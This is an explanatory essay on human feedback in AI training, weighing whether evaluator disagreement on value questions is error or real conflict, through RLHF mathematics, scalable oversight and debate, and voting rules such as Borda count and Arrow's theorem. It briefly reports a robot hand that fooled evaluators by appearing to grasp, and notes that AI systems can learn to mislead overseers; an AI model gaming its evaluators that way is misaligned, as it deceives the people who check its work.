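# Is overseeing AI on value questions a search for truth or a vote? RLHF critics, social choice theorists and scalable oversight researchers

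## Human feedback, scalable oversight and two explanations of disagreement

Companies train AI chatbots partly by paying people, called evaluators or annotators, to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones picked. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators often disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites three early projects in which evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, in 63% to 77% of cases.

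Such disagreement has two main explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that the question has an answer that is correct for everyone, and some evaluators got it wrong. The developer then faces a truth-finding problem, in which the evaluators' judgments are fallible evidence and better evidence or better judges will help. The other is that the evaluators want different things and nobody made a mistake. The developer then faces a preference-aggregation problem. It must combine conflicting wants into one decision, and more careful judging will not settle how to do that. The two explanations are hardest to tell apart on value-laden questions, where informed people can differ because they want or value different things.

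Casper and 31 co-authors surveyed the flaws of RLHF and argued that a single reward function (a rule that gives each answer one score) cannot represent people with conflicting values. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that combining evaluators' judgments is a problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences or judgments become collective decisions. Scalable oversight researchers build methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided, and they mostly try to help the judge reach the correct answer.

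### How RLHF turns choices into training

RLHF starts from a model that a developer has already trained on large amounts of text. The developer first collects comparisons by showing evaluators a prompt with two of the model's answers and asking them to choose one. The developer then uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single score meant to predict human approval. Finally, the developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce answers that score well. Because people are slow and expensive, the reward model scores the many answers that no evaluator will read.

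The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score of answer y. The chance that an evaluator prefers y to another answer z is then

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all the comparisons.

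The formula has a single r for all evaluators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this assumes evaluators are interchangeable and that, when two of them choose differently, their choices are noisy observations of one common truth. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators choose y over z. The best-fitting gap between the scores of y and z is about 0.41, because the logistic function of 0.41 is 0.6. The gap is the same whether all 100 were judging a fact and 40 got it wrong, or 60 wanted one thing and 40 wanted another. Once the developer has pooled the choices, nobody can use the fitted scores to distinguish these two cases.

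Training against the scores can then enlarge the gap. The developer usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, (1/β) × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old model's, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies the old probability of an answer with score r by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, with the 0.41 gap between their scores. At β = 1 the trained model gives y 60% of the time, which matches the share of evaluators who prefer it. At β = 5 it gives y 88% of the time. That is an improvement if y is the true answer, but if y is only what 60% of people prefer, the other 40% now get their preferred answer just 12% of the time.

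### Scalable oversight and debate

RLHF also needs evaluators who can judge the outputs they are shown, and often they cannot. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They cite another in which programmers overlooked security holes that an AI assistant had put in their code. Both experiments are old for the field, but the difficulty grows as AI systems improve, because the work gets harder to check and the people checking it stay the same. When a task is too hard for one evaluator, the next will often make the same mistake. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight", is meant to solve this problem.

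Debate is one of the best-known proposals. Two AIs argue for rival answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, the first has no answer, and Bali wins. The judge did not need to know about passport services, because the AIs had an incentive to raise the relevant facts. The hope is that the most convincing arguments will also be the most truthful. Irving and Askell warn that a judge who accepts whatever flatters a bias would come out of a debate more biased than before.

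The traveller in this example is choosing for one person, and the debate helps to find the trip that best suits that person's tastes, given the facts about passports and weather. So a question about wants can still be a truth-finding problem if the wants all belong to one person. Irving and Askell write mainly about aligning AI with an individual's values, because they think this is already hard enough. Two friends with opposite tastes who had to share one booking would have a further problem that facts about passports couldn't solve.

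### A misstated summary and a one-sided essay

Suppose a news article reports that a drug trial found no benefit, but a machine-written summary says the trial found one. Evaluators may well disagree about whether the summary is accurate, but they can settle the question by checking the article. An evaluator who approved the summary would normally withdraw that approval after seeing the relevant sentence.

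A user might ask an assistant for an essay arguing one side of the abortion debate, with no counterarguments, and two evaluators might disagree about whether the assistant should write it. One thinks people are entitled to help with any lawful argument. The other dislikes the idea of a machine writing persuasion on such a subject for anyone who asks. They could agree on all the facts and still give different answers.

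The companies have had to decide how their models should handle requests to argue for a contested view. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, has the assistant generally fulfil requests to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Its example, an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys, is less contentious than abortion. Both of the imagined evaluators could find support in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It says the company trains its model Claude not to take sides on subjects such as abortion rights, but wants it to give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. It also lists, among the character traits used in training, a refusal to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

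Some evidence suggests that questions of this kind divide the public too. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on which the best behaviour might be subjective. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI accepts that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone. But the participants judged each prompt in isolation, with little time to deliberate, so the survey cannot show how much of the disagreement would have remained after a long discussion.

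Plenty of disagreement is more mundane. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why evaluators disagree, found that they differed over how long an answer should be, how to format it, when the assistant should refuse, and matters of taste. It also notes that the public version of one dataset, HelpSteer2, leaves out the samples with high disagreement. Leaving them out makes sense if the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but less sense if some people like short answers and others like long ones.

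Evaluators may also disagree because they read an ambiguous question in different ways. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists this as a source of disagreement alongside differences in values. Or they may have had no view at all and picked an answer only because the task required one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think this is common, particularly on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Taken alone, a 60–40 split on a moral question is therefore weak evidence that evaluators' moral views split 60–40.

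### What more evaluators can settle

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a classic argument for asking many people a factual question. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the modern version. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and the members' chances of being right are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1.

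Suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether the drug-trial summary is accurate. Three evaluators voting by majority are right 65% of the time, and 101 are right about 98% of the time. Individual errors mostly cancel out, leaving the evaluators' slight tendency to be right.

The essay is different. Let 60% of the population want the assistant to write it and 40% want it to decline. More evaluators give the developer a more exact measurement of that split:

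| Evaluators | Chance that the majority is right about a fact, if each is right 60% of the time | Margin of error (95%) in measuring a 60–40 split of wants |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | ±29 percentage points |
| 101 | 98% | ±10 points |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | ±3 points |

The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a random sample of 101 people from the divided population would also show a majority for the essay about 98% of the time. But that majority only shows the developer which side is larger. Even a sample of a million people would not settle whether the larger side should get its way or whether the assistant should do something different for each side.

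Condorcet's conditions matter a good deal even for questions of fact. If each evaluator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate. Independence is the condition that real evaluators are most likely to break. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that shared evidence, training or ways of looking at a problem will make evaluators' errors coincide even if they never talk to each other. Suppose that on 70% of summaries the errors are easy to see and each evaluator is right 75% of the time, while on the other 30% the wording misleads people and each is right only 25% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%. But the majority of a large group is right on nearly all of the easy summaries and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so it is right about 70% of the time, however many more evaluators the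 developer adds.

A robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues cite has the same structure. Evaluators watched flat images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping. More evaluators watching the same images would have made the same mistake, but someone watching from the side could have corrected it. Debate is supposed to provide this kind of missing information by giving an opponent a reason to point out the trick.

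Both groups of researchers can be concerned with both facts and values. Conitzer and colleagues include voting on factual questions, which political theorists study as "epistemic democracy", among the uses of social choice theory. And some philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers, in which case the evaluators who disagree about the essay could simply be wrong. Condorcet's theorem can apply to moral questions too, if they have correct answers that don't depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that even a moral standard constructed by a society would do, as long as the society constructed it before the vote. They also call the existence of such answers controversial.

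Most value-laden questions also involve facts, and better oversight can narrow the disagreement that rests on them. Suppose a quarter of those who object to the abortion essay do so because they believe the assistant would refuse to write one for the other side. Showing them that it writes both would move the split from 60–40 to 70–30. The remaining 30% already knew this and still object. Training and knowledge do not reliably remove this kind of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes the disagreement it found among expert evaluators as normative, a product of the different frameworks they brought to the work. Irving and Askell expect that people and cultures would disagree about which actions are good even in reflective equilibrium, the view a person would hold after removing errors, learning the relevant facts and thinking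 at length. Nobody can test this expectation.

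## Casper and co-authors: one reward function cannot represent people who disagree

Casper and colleagues make their argument about conflicting values in one short paragraph of a long survey, so it needs some unpacking. They start from the observation that people differ in what they prefer, what they know and how well they can judge. The usual mathematics of RLHF leaves no room for this. It treats all feedback as coming from one person:

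y = f(H, x, ε)

In this formula, x is the example shown, H is "the human", whose desires supposedly follow one reward function, ε is random noise, and y is the resulting judgment. Because there is only one H, if two evaluators judge the same x differently, the formula can only count the difference as noise. The fitted function then matches the majority's preference, which may disadvantage under-represented groups. The match with the majority is exact only when there are two answers. With more, RLHF follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Casper and colleagues conclude that fitting one reward function to people who disagree is a "fundamentally misspecified" problem.

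A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In the earlier 60–40 example, the fitted gap of 0.41 implies that each evaluator chooses y 60% of the time. If the evaluators are really two camps, one that always chooses y and one that never does, this is wrong for every evaluator. Collecting more comparisons or using more careful evaluators would not correct the error.

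Whether "the majority wins" depends on the rest of the pipeline. A gap of 0.41 still shows that the vote was fairly close. The minority loses out if the developer trains hard to maximize the scores, or replaces the individual judgments with one combined label before fitting. *Diverging Preferences* tested a reward model trained on combined labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which evaluators rate answers from 1 to 5. The model's scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when evaluators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual judgment did not solve the problem.

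### Why they call the problem fundamental

Casper and colleagues call a problem "tractable" if better methods could address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Careless mistakes are tractable because developers can improve working conditions and check quality, and so is an unrepresentative pool of evaluators, because developers can recruit differently. Conflicting values are fundamental because representative recruiting does not remove them. If the public splits 60–40 on a question, a perfectly representative pool will split the same way, and the developer will still have to fit a single reward function to both groups' answers.

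In an appendix, Casper and co-authors justify each label in a line or two, and their justification for this problem begins with "Trivial". They describe the problem as a limitation of AI alignment rather than of RLHF. This seems inconsistent with their definition, because giving up RLHF won't help if no method can align an AI with people who want incompatible things.

Casper and co-authors seem to make two claims at once. The first is that a function giving each answer a single score cannot describe people who rank the answers differently. That is true, but a developer can solve this problem by fitting several functions or by giving the function information about the user. The second is that an AI that must do one thing cannot satisfy people who want incompatible things, and better modelling cannot change that.

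### An overlooked benefit or two groups of people

Elsewhere in the survey, Casper and colleagues give a numerical example of how comparisons can mislead. An evaluator always recognises that type A actions are worth 1, but sees a value of 10 in type B actions in only 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the evaluator overlooks that value and concludes that they are worth 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices scores A 0.41 higher than B. But the values the evaluator saw in B average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times the value of A, and if the overlooked value was really there, B is always worth 10.

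Better information would correct the evaluator's mistake. If someone pointed out the benefit each time, B would win every comparison. Asking for ratings instead of choices would also help, since B's average rating of 4 is higher than the other option's 1, although Casper and colleagues warn that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated.

In a variation that is not in their paper, the 40% and the 60% are groups of people. Of 100 users, 40 get a benefit of 10 from B and 60 get nothing from it, while everybody gets 1 from A. The comparisons still come out 60–40 for A and the fitted scores are the same as before, even though this time nobody has overlooked anything.

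| What the developer provides | Total benefit | Benefit to the worst-off user | Users who get their preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| B for everyone | 400 | 0 | 40 |
| Each user's own choice | 460 | 1 | 100 |

If everyone must get the same thing, B has the higher total benefit, but A wins a majority vote and is better for the worst-off. Adding up the benefits assumes that a gain of 10 for one person is worth as much as a gain of 1 for each of ten others. The original example didn't need this assumption because all the values belonged to one evaluator. Giving each user their preferred option scores best in every column of the table, but it only works if the developer can tell users apart and nobody minds what the others receive.

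### What the early agreement rates measured

Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% as evidence. Choosing at random would give 50%. The rates are now old, dating from 2020 to 2022, and the three projects they come from did not all measure the same thing.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), evaluators compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They agreed with one another 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported 73% agreement among the evaluators who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group.

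The 63% figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) and measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They also did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. So the disagreement probably reflects different readings of the task and oversights, as well as any differences in values.

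An agreement rate alone can't distinguish these causes. If every question has a correct answer and each evaluator independently finds it 84% of the time, two evaluators will agree 73% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if nobody ever errs, everyone agrees on 46% of the questions, and people split evenly on the rest. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed their comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can apparently settle much of the disagreement over summaries, though colleagues who designed a task together may converge more easily than strangers would.

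Casper and colleagues also point to who the evaluators were. Ouyang and colleagues worked with about 40 contractors, and in their demographic data 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect feedback data, about 75% of these contractors were under 35 and 90% had a degree. OpenAI chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers, which would tend to raise the agreement rate. The survey found no such information for GPT-4 and later work. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data at one stage of the project.

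### Separating conflicting values from other causes

Developers could learn more by asking the same person twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish people who waver from people who firmly disagree. Take a 60–40 result again. Two evaluators picked at random will differ 48% of the time, whether the population consists of two firm camps or of people who each choose y with a probability of 60%. But if each evaluator judges the pair again, members of the firm camps never change their answer and the waverers change theirs 48% of the time. In general,

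(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement of people with themselves) = τ/2

where τ measures how much people's stable leanings differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (two equal and completely firm camps). The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of remembering what they said. A large τ doesn't prove a conflict of values either, because someone who always misses the same error will also answer consistently.

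Researchers rarely collect such repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They were more consistent when their first preference had been strong (74%) than when it had been slight (59%). These people agreed with themselves about as often as the evaluators in the early projects agreed with one another. If those evaluators were as inconsistent, little of the disagreement Casper and colleagues cite would be firm. But a test of ten people comparing personalised chatbot answers is weak evidence about how consistently people compared summaries in 2020.

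*Diverging Preferences* looked for causes in the answers themselves. Evaluators took opposite sides on about 39% of 10,000 pairs in a dataset called MultiPref and 24% of 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. The researchers then read small samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
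|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Better checking would most clearly help with errors, but they account for a minority of the disagreement. This supports Casper and colleagues' complaint that RLHF treats real differences as noise. But most of the differences are about style, which a chatbot can accommodate by giving short answers to one user and long answers to another. The refusals come closest to a conflict of values, but they hardly appear in HelpSteer2. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations of the recorded answers.

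*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models. Many were about the participants' values or matters that divide their communities. Before the conversations, participants rated how much different qualities of an AI mattered to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qualities such as factuality and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people differed widely on how much it mattered. They answered these questions only once, so we don't know how many would have given a similar rating a month later.

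Ghafouri and colleagues found a reason for caution in PRISM, where some participants had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One participant gave a "Hello" and its polite reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of cases and had made one up on the spot in another 32%. On value-laden content, they mostly found preferences made up on the spot.

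Forced choices can also exaggerate conflict, because people who would pick different winners may still be content with the same answer. *Hidden Consensus* had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. At least two answers won majority approval on 79% of the 107 prompts, but random approval at the 65% rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts, so the acceptance rate is the more useful finding.

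Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) grouped judgments by the values inferred to be behind them, and this removed nearly all the disagreement on two datasets. Part of that reduction may be automatic, because splitting judgments into smaller groups tends to reduce the disagreement within them whatever the reason for the split.

The early agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to how far people's values conflict. But Casper and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on those rates, because it requires only that people firmly want different things on some questions, as they probably do with the abortion essay.

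### When the minority knows something

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement can be informative in objective tasks, where there is a correct answer, as well as in subjective ones. Evaluators who label hate speech differ partly because they have different experience and expertise, and a majority vote can discard the judgments of those who know most. Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think all disagreement is useful, so a developer still has to work out which disagreements to keep.

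In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that whether disagreement between evaluators is noise depends on the task. If evaluators are counting the words in a document, their differences are noise. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs, so their differences are worth recording, though some will still be mistakes. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell the story of researchers who wrote such detailed rules for rating television violence that evaluators agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

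### Hard tasks, conflicting groups and democracy

Casper and colleagues treat combining preferences as only one part of oversight. Two other fundamental problems they list are that people cannot evaluate difficult work well and that AI systems can learn to mislead them. Both would remain if there were only one evaluator, or if all evaluators had the same values. Debate, which the paper mentions as one way AI could help evaluators, is meant to address problems like these.

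Casper and co-authors think developers can improve on majority rule by modelling evaluators separately, adapting models to individuals, or combining judgments in more sophisticated ways. But they say none of this solves the underlying problem, because an AI system cannot be aligned with several groups whose views conflict. That claim is too strong for disagreements about length or format, where each group can have its own version of the assistant. It holds for the abortion essay, because the evaluators who object don't want the assistant to write it for anyone, so a version that refuses only them would not satisfy them.

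Casper and colleagues compare this situation with democracy. Democracies also ask individuals what they want and generally fail to satisfy everyone, yet people tend to find them more acceptable than less democratic systems. They want researchers to study RLHF through social choice theory and ask whether its way of combining preferences is normatively acceptable, meaning whether people have good reason to accept it even when they lose. They also want companies to disclose how their reward models treat disagreement, including whether they count it as noise. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how a company combined its evaluators' choices.

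## Social choice theorists: RLHF already applies a voting rule, so choose it openly

Casper and colleagues wanted researchers to study RLHF through social choice theory, and less than a year later Conitzer and colleagues set out a programme for doing so. They point out that a developer who trains one model on many people's judgments is already combining those judgments by some rule, usually without having chosen it. Social choice theorists have spent decades comparing such rules, so Conitzer and colleagues think developers should choose one deliberately and openly.

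Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that disagreements about values call for something other than estimating one true ranking. They judge a method by axioms, conditions that any acceptable way of combining preferences should meet. One axiom is that if everybody prefers y to z, the combined result should put y above z.

### Four questions about human feedback

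Conitzer and colleagues ask, among other things, whom to consult, in what format, how to combine the answers, and how people's stated judgments relate to what they really want.

Social choice theorists start with everyone the AI system will affect when they consider whom to ask. That is far more people than a developer can consult, so the developer could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. In practice, many projects simply hired evaluators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

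A good feedback format is easy to use, informative about people's preferences and suitable for training. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy and produce tidy data, but it would reveal nothing about people's preferences. Free-text comments can reveal a great deal, but in 2024 developers had no good way to train on them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose between formats, including rankings, ratings and general principles, and using a language model to convert the results into a common form.

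Stated judgments can differ from real preferences because people exaggerate. Suppose two evaluators give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly thinks it deserves 3. If the third evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median (the middle rating) would stay at 6, so exaggerating would gain them nothing. But every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

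People may also be undecided or biased, and a developer might want to correct for that. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" preferences behind such corrections are real, and whether a company could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Three voting rules, three winners

To show how much the method of combining matters, Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three answers to one prompt:

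| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of C's supporters then move to A and two to B, and A beats B by 12 to 11. The final order is A, B, C.

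Ranked pairs compares options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10) and C to A (15–8). These majorities form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, which leaves the order B, C, A.

If the 23 voters have all reported exactly what they want, no further evidence about them will show which of these results is correct.

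### Why RLHF behaves like a Borda count

Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that RLHF's reward model ranks answers by Borda count. They assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever scores it gives the others. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until no small change would improve the fit. For every answer y, this happens when

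average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

Here σ is the logistic function, P is the share of people who prefer y, and z runs over all the answers, with y against itself counting as a tie. The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for y, and the right-hand side is its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Because σ is increasing, an answer with a higher r(y) has a higher predicted win rate against the same set of answers, so it must also have a higher Borda score.

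In the example, C wins 25 of its 46 individual comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The fitted reward model scores C about 0.06 higher than B, which implies that 51% of people prefer C to B. But only 10 of the 23 people do, so RLHF favours C against the majority's preference.

No other scores would fit all three contests. To match the 12–11 result, A must score 0.09 above B. To match the other two, B must score 0.26 above C, and C 0.63 above A. Together, these gaps would put A 0.98 above itself, which is impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this kind of argument in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that a single score per answer can never reproduce a majority cycle.

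C is still a defensible choice. Only four voters rank it last, compared with eight for B and 11 for A. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Its critics complain that this rewards blandness.

A small change in how developers prepare the data can change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the 23-voter example, each answer wins one contest, so all three would get the same score.

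### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of C to the three answers, and the voters are indifferent between C and its paraphrase. Counting ties as half a win, B now wins 37 comparisons, C and its paraphrase win 36.5 each, and A wins 28. B has overtaken C, although no voter has changed their mind. This happens because B beats C head to head and so beats every copy of C too, whereas C only ties with its copies.

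Adding a paraphrase of A instead would help C, because C beats A head to head and B narrowly loses to A. C would then lead B by 40 to 35. The winner can therefore depend on which answers the model happened to repeat. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that reduces an answer's weight as the number of similar answers grows. The developer still has to define "similar", and people might well disagree about whether two answers on abortion that differ by one caveat are the same.

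### Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit voting step to RLHF and call the result reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. They describe two versions but tested neither.

In one version, several people act as a jury and rank the possible answers to each prompt. The developer chooses a rule for combining their rankings and fits the reward model to the result. If the 23 voters were the jury and the developer chose ranked pairs, the reward model would learn to favour B.

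In the other version, the developer fits a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then generates many imaginary evaluators who resemble the affected population, predicts how each would rate the answer, and combines the ratings into a single score for training.

Unlike rankings, ratings can show how much people care. In the earlier example, a safe option is worth 1 to all 100 users, while a divisive option is worth 10 to 40 of them and nothing to the other 60. A jury's rankings would show only that the safe option wins 60–40. With accurate ratings, the developer could take the average, which favours the divisive option by 4 to 1, or the median, which favours the safe option by 1 to 0. But the whole approach depends on predicting the views of people nobody has asked.

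### When the reward model overrides everyone

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score. Real reward models calculate each answer's score from its features, using the same parameters for every answer. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that such a model can rank z above y even if every evaluator prefers y to z, because the weights that best fit all the comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order.

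Every standard voting rule respects unanimous preferences. Unanimity is rare, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, but it is the clearest signal evaluators can give. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that never overrides it, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that overrides it less often than the usual method does.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

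In a counterpart to Saravanan and colleagues' result about waverers and firm camps, Halpern and colleagues report proofs that a developer with one comparison per person cannot tell whether people are generally indifferent between two answers or evenly split between strong opposite preferences. The developer therefore cannot identify deeply divisive answers in order to avoid them. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough.

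Nash learning from human feedback uses the comparisons without turning them into a single score. It treats training as a game between two models, each rewarded for giving the answer that more people prefer, and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat on average. For the 23 voters, with no other constraint on training, the mix is B 64% of the time, A 27%, and C, which RLHF ranks first, only 9%.

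Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared the worst cases of the two methods. They assume that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the method delivers, so 1 is perfect. They write β for how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more, but η avoids confusion with the β used earlier for training strength. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

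(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Nash learning reaches this limit when it has enough data. At η = 5, a person who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, so Nash learning guarantees at least 39% of the best possible average benefit. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

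RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when η is large. It can become far worse when developers limit how far training may move the model, as they normally do. Ordinary preferences may cause much less trouble.

A rule that does well on average can still leave a minority with nothing. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that when two answers are almost tied, both RLHF and Nash learning can end up always giving the slightly more popular one. They propose a method that gives each answer a probability closer to the share of people who rank it first. Under exact proportionality, the assistant would write the abortion essay for 60% of requests and decline the other 40%, which would probably satisfy neither side.

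In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning's guarantee to every group the developer names in advance. Their method can give different answers to users from different groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case for giving groups different answers, because people rarely mind what others drink.

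Developers can also fit a separate reward model for each cluster of like-minded evaluators, then let users choose between the assistants or show them several answers at once. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners splitting up to go to different restaurants. They warn that this approach can divide people unnecessarily and would not suit a government that wants one system for all its citizens.

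### Arrow's theorem and the choice of a rule

The best-known objection to combining preferences comes from social choice theory. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions unless it is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The rule must work for any set of rankings, always give a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two.

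The Borda count breaks the last condition. Adding a paraphrase of C reversed the order of B and C, although none of the 23 voters changed how they ranked the two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should relax this condition, which leaves many usable rules. RLHF is also subject to Arrow's theorem, so the theorem is no reason to keep RLHF as it is. The theorem applies only to rankings, so ratings that are comparable between people would avoid it, if such ratings exist.

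Choosing among the remaining rules is a value judgment. A developer who wants broadly acceptable answers has a reason to use the Borda count, unlike one who thinks majorities should prevail. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to turn some social goals, such as maximising total welfare while limiting the harm to any group, into training methods. But someone has to set that limit, and setting it by vote would require choosing a voting rule first.

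Social choice theorists can fairly reply that developers make this judgment whether or not they notice. People may also find it easier to agree on rules than on outcomes. Two evaluators who disagree about the abortion essay could both accept that a paraphrase shouldn't change the result.

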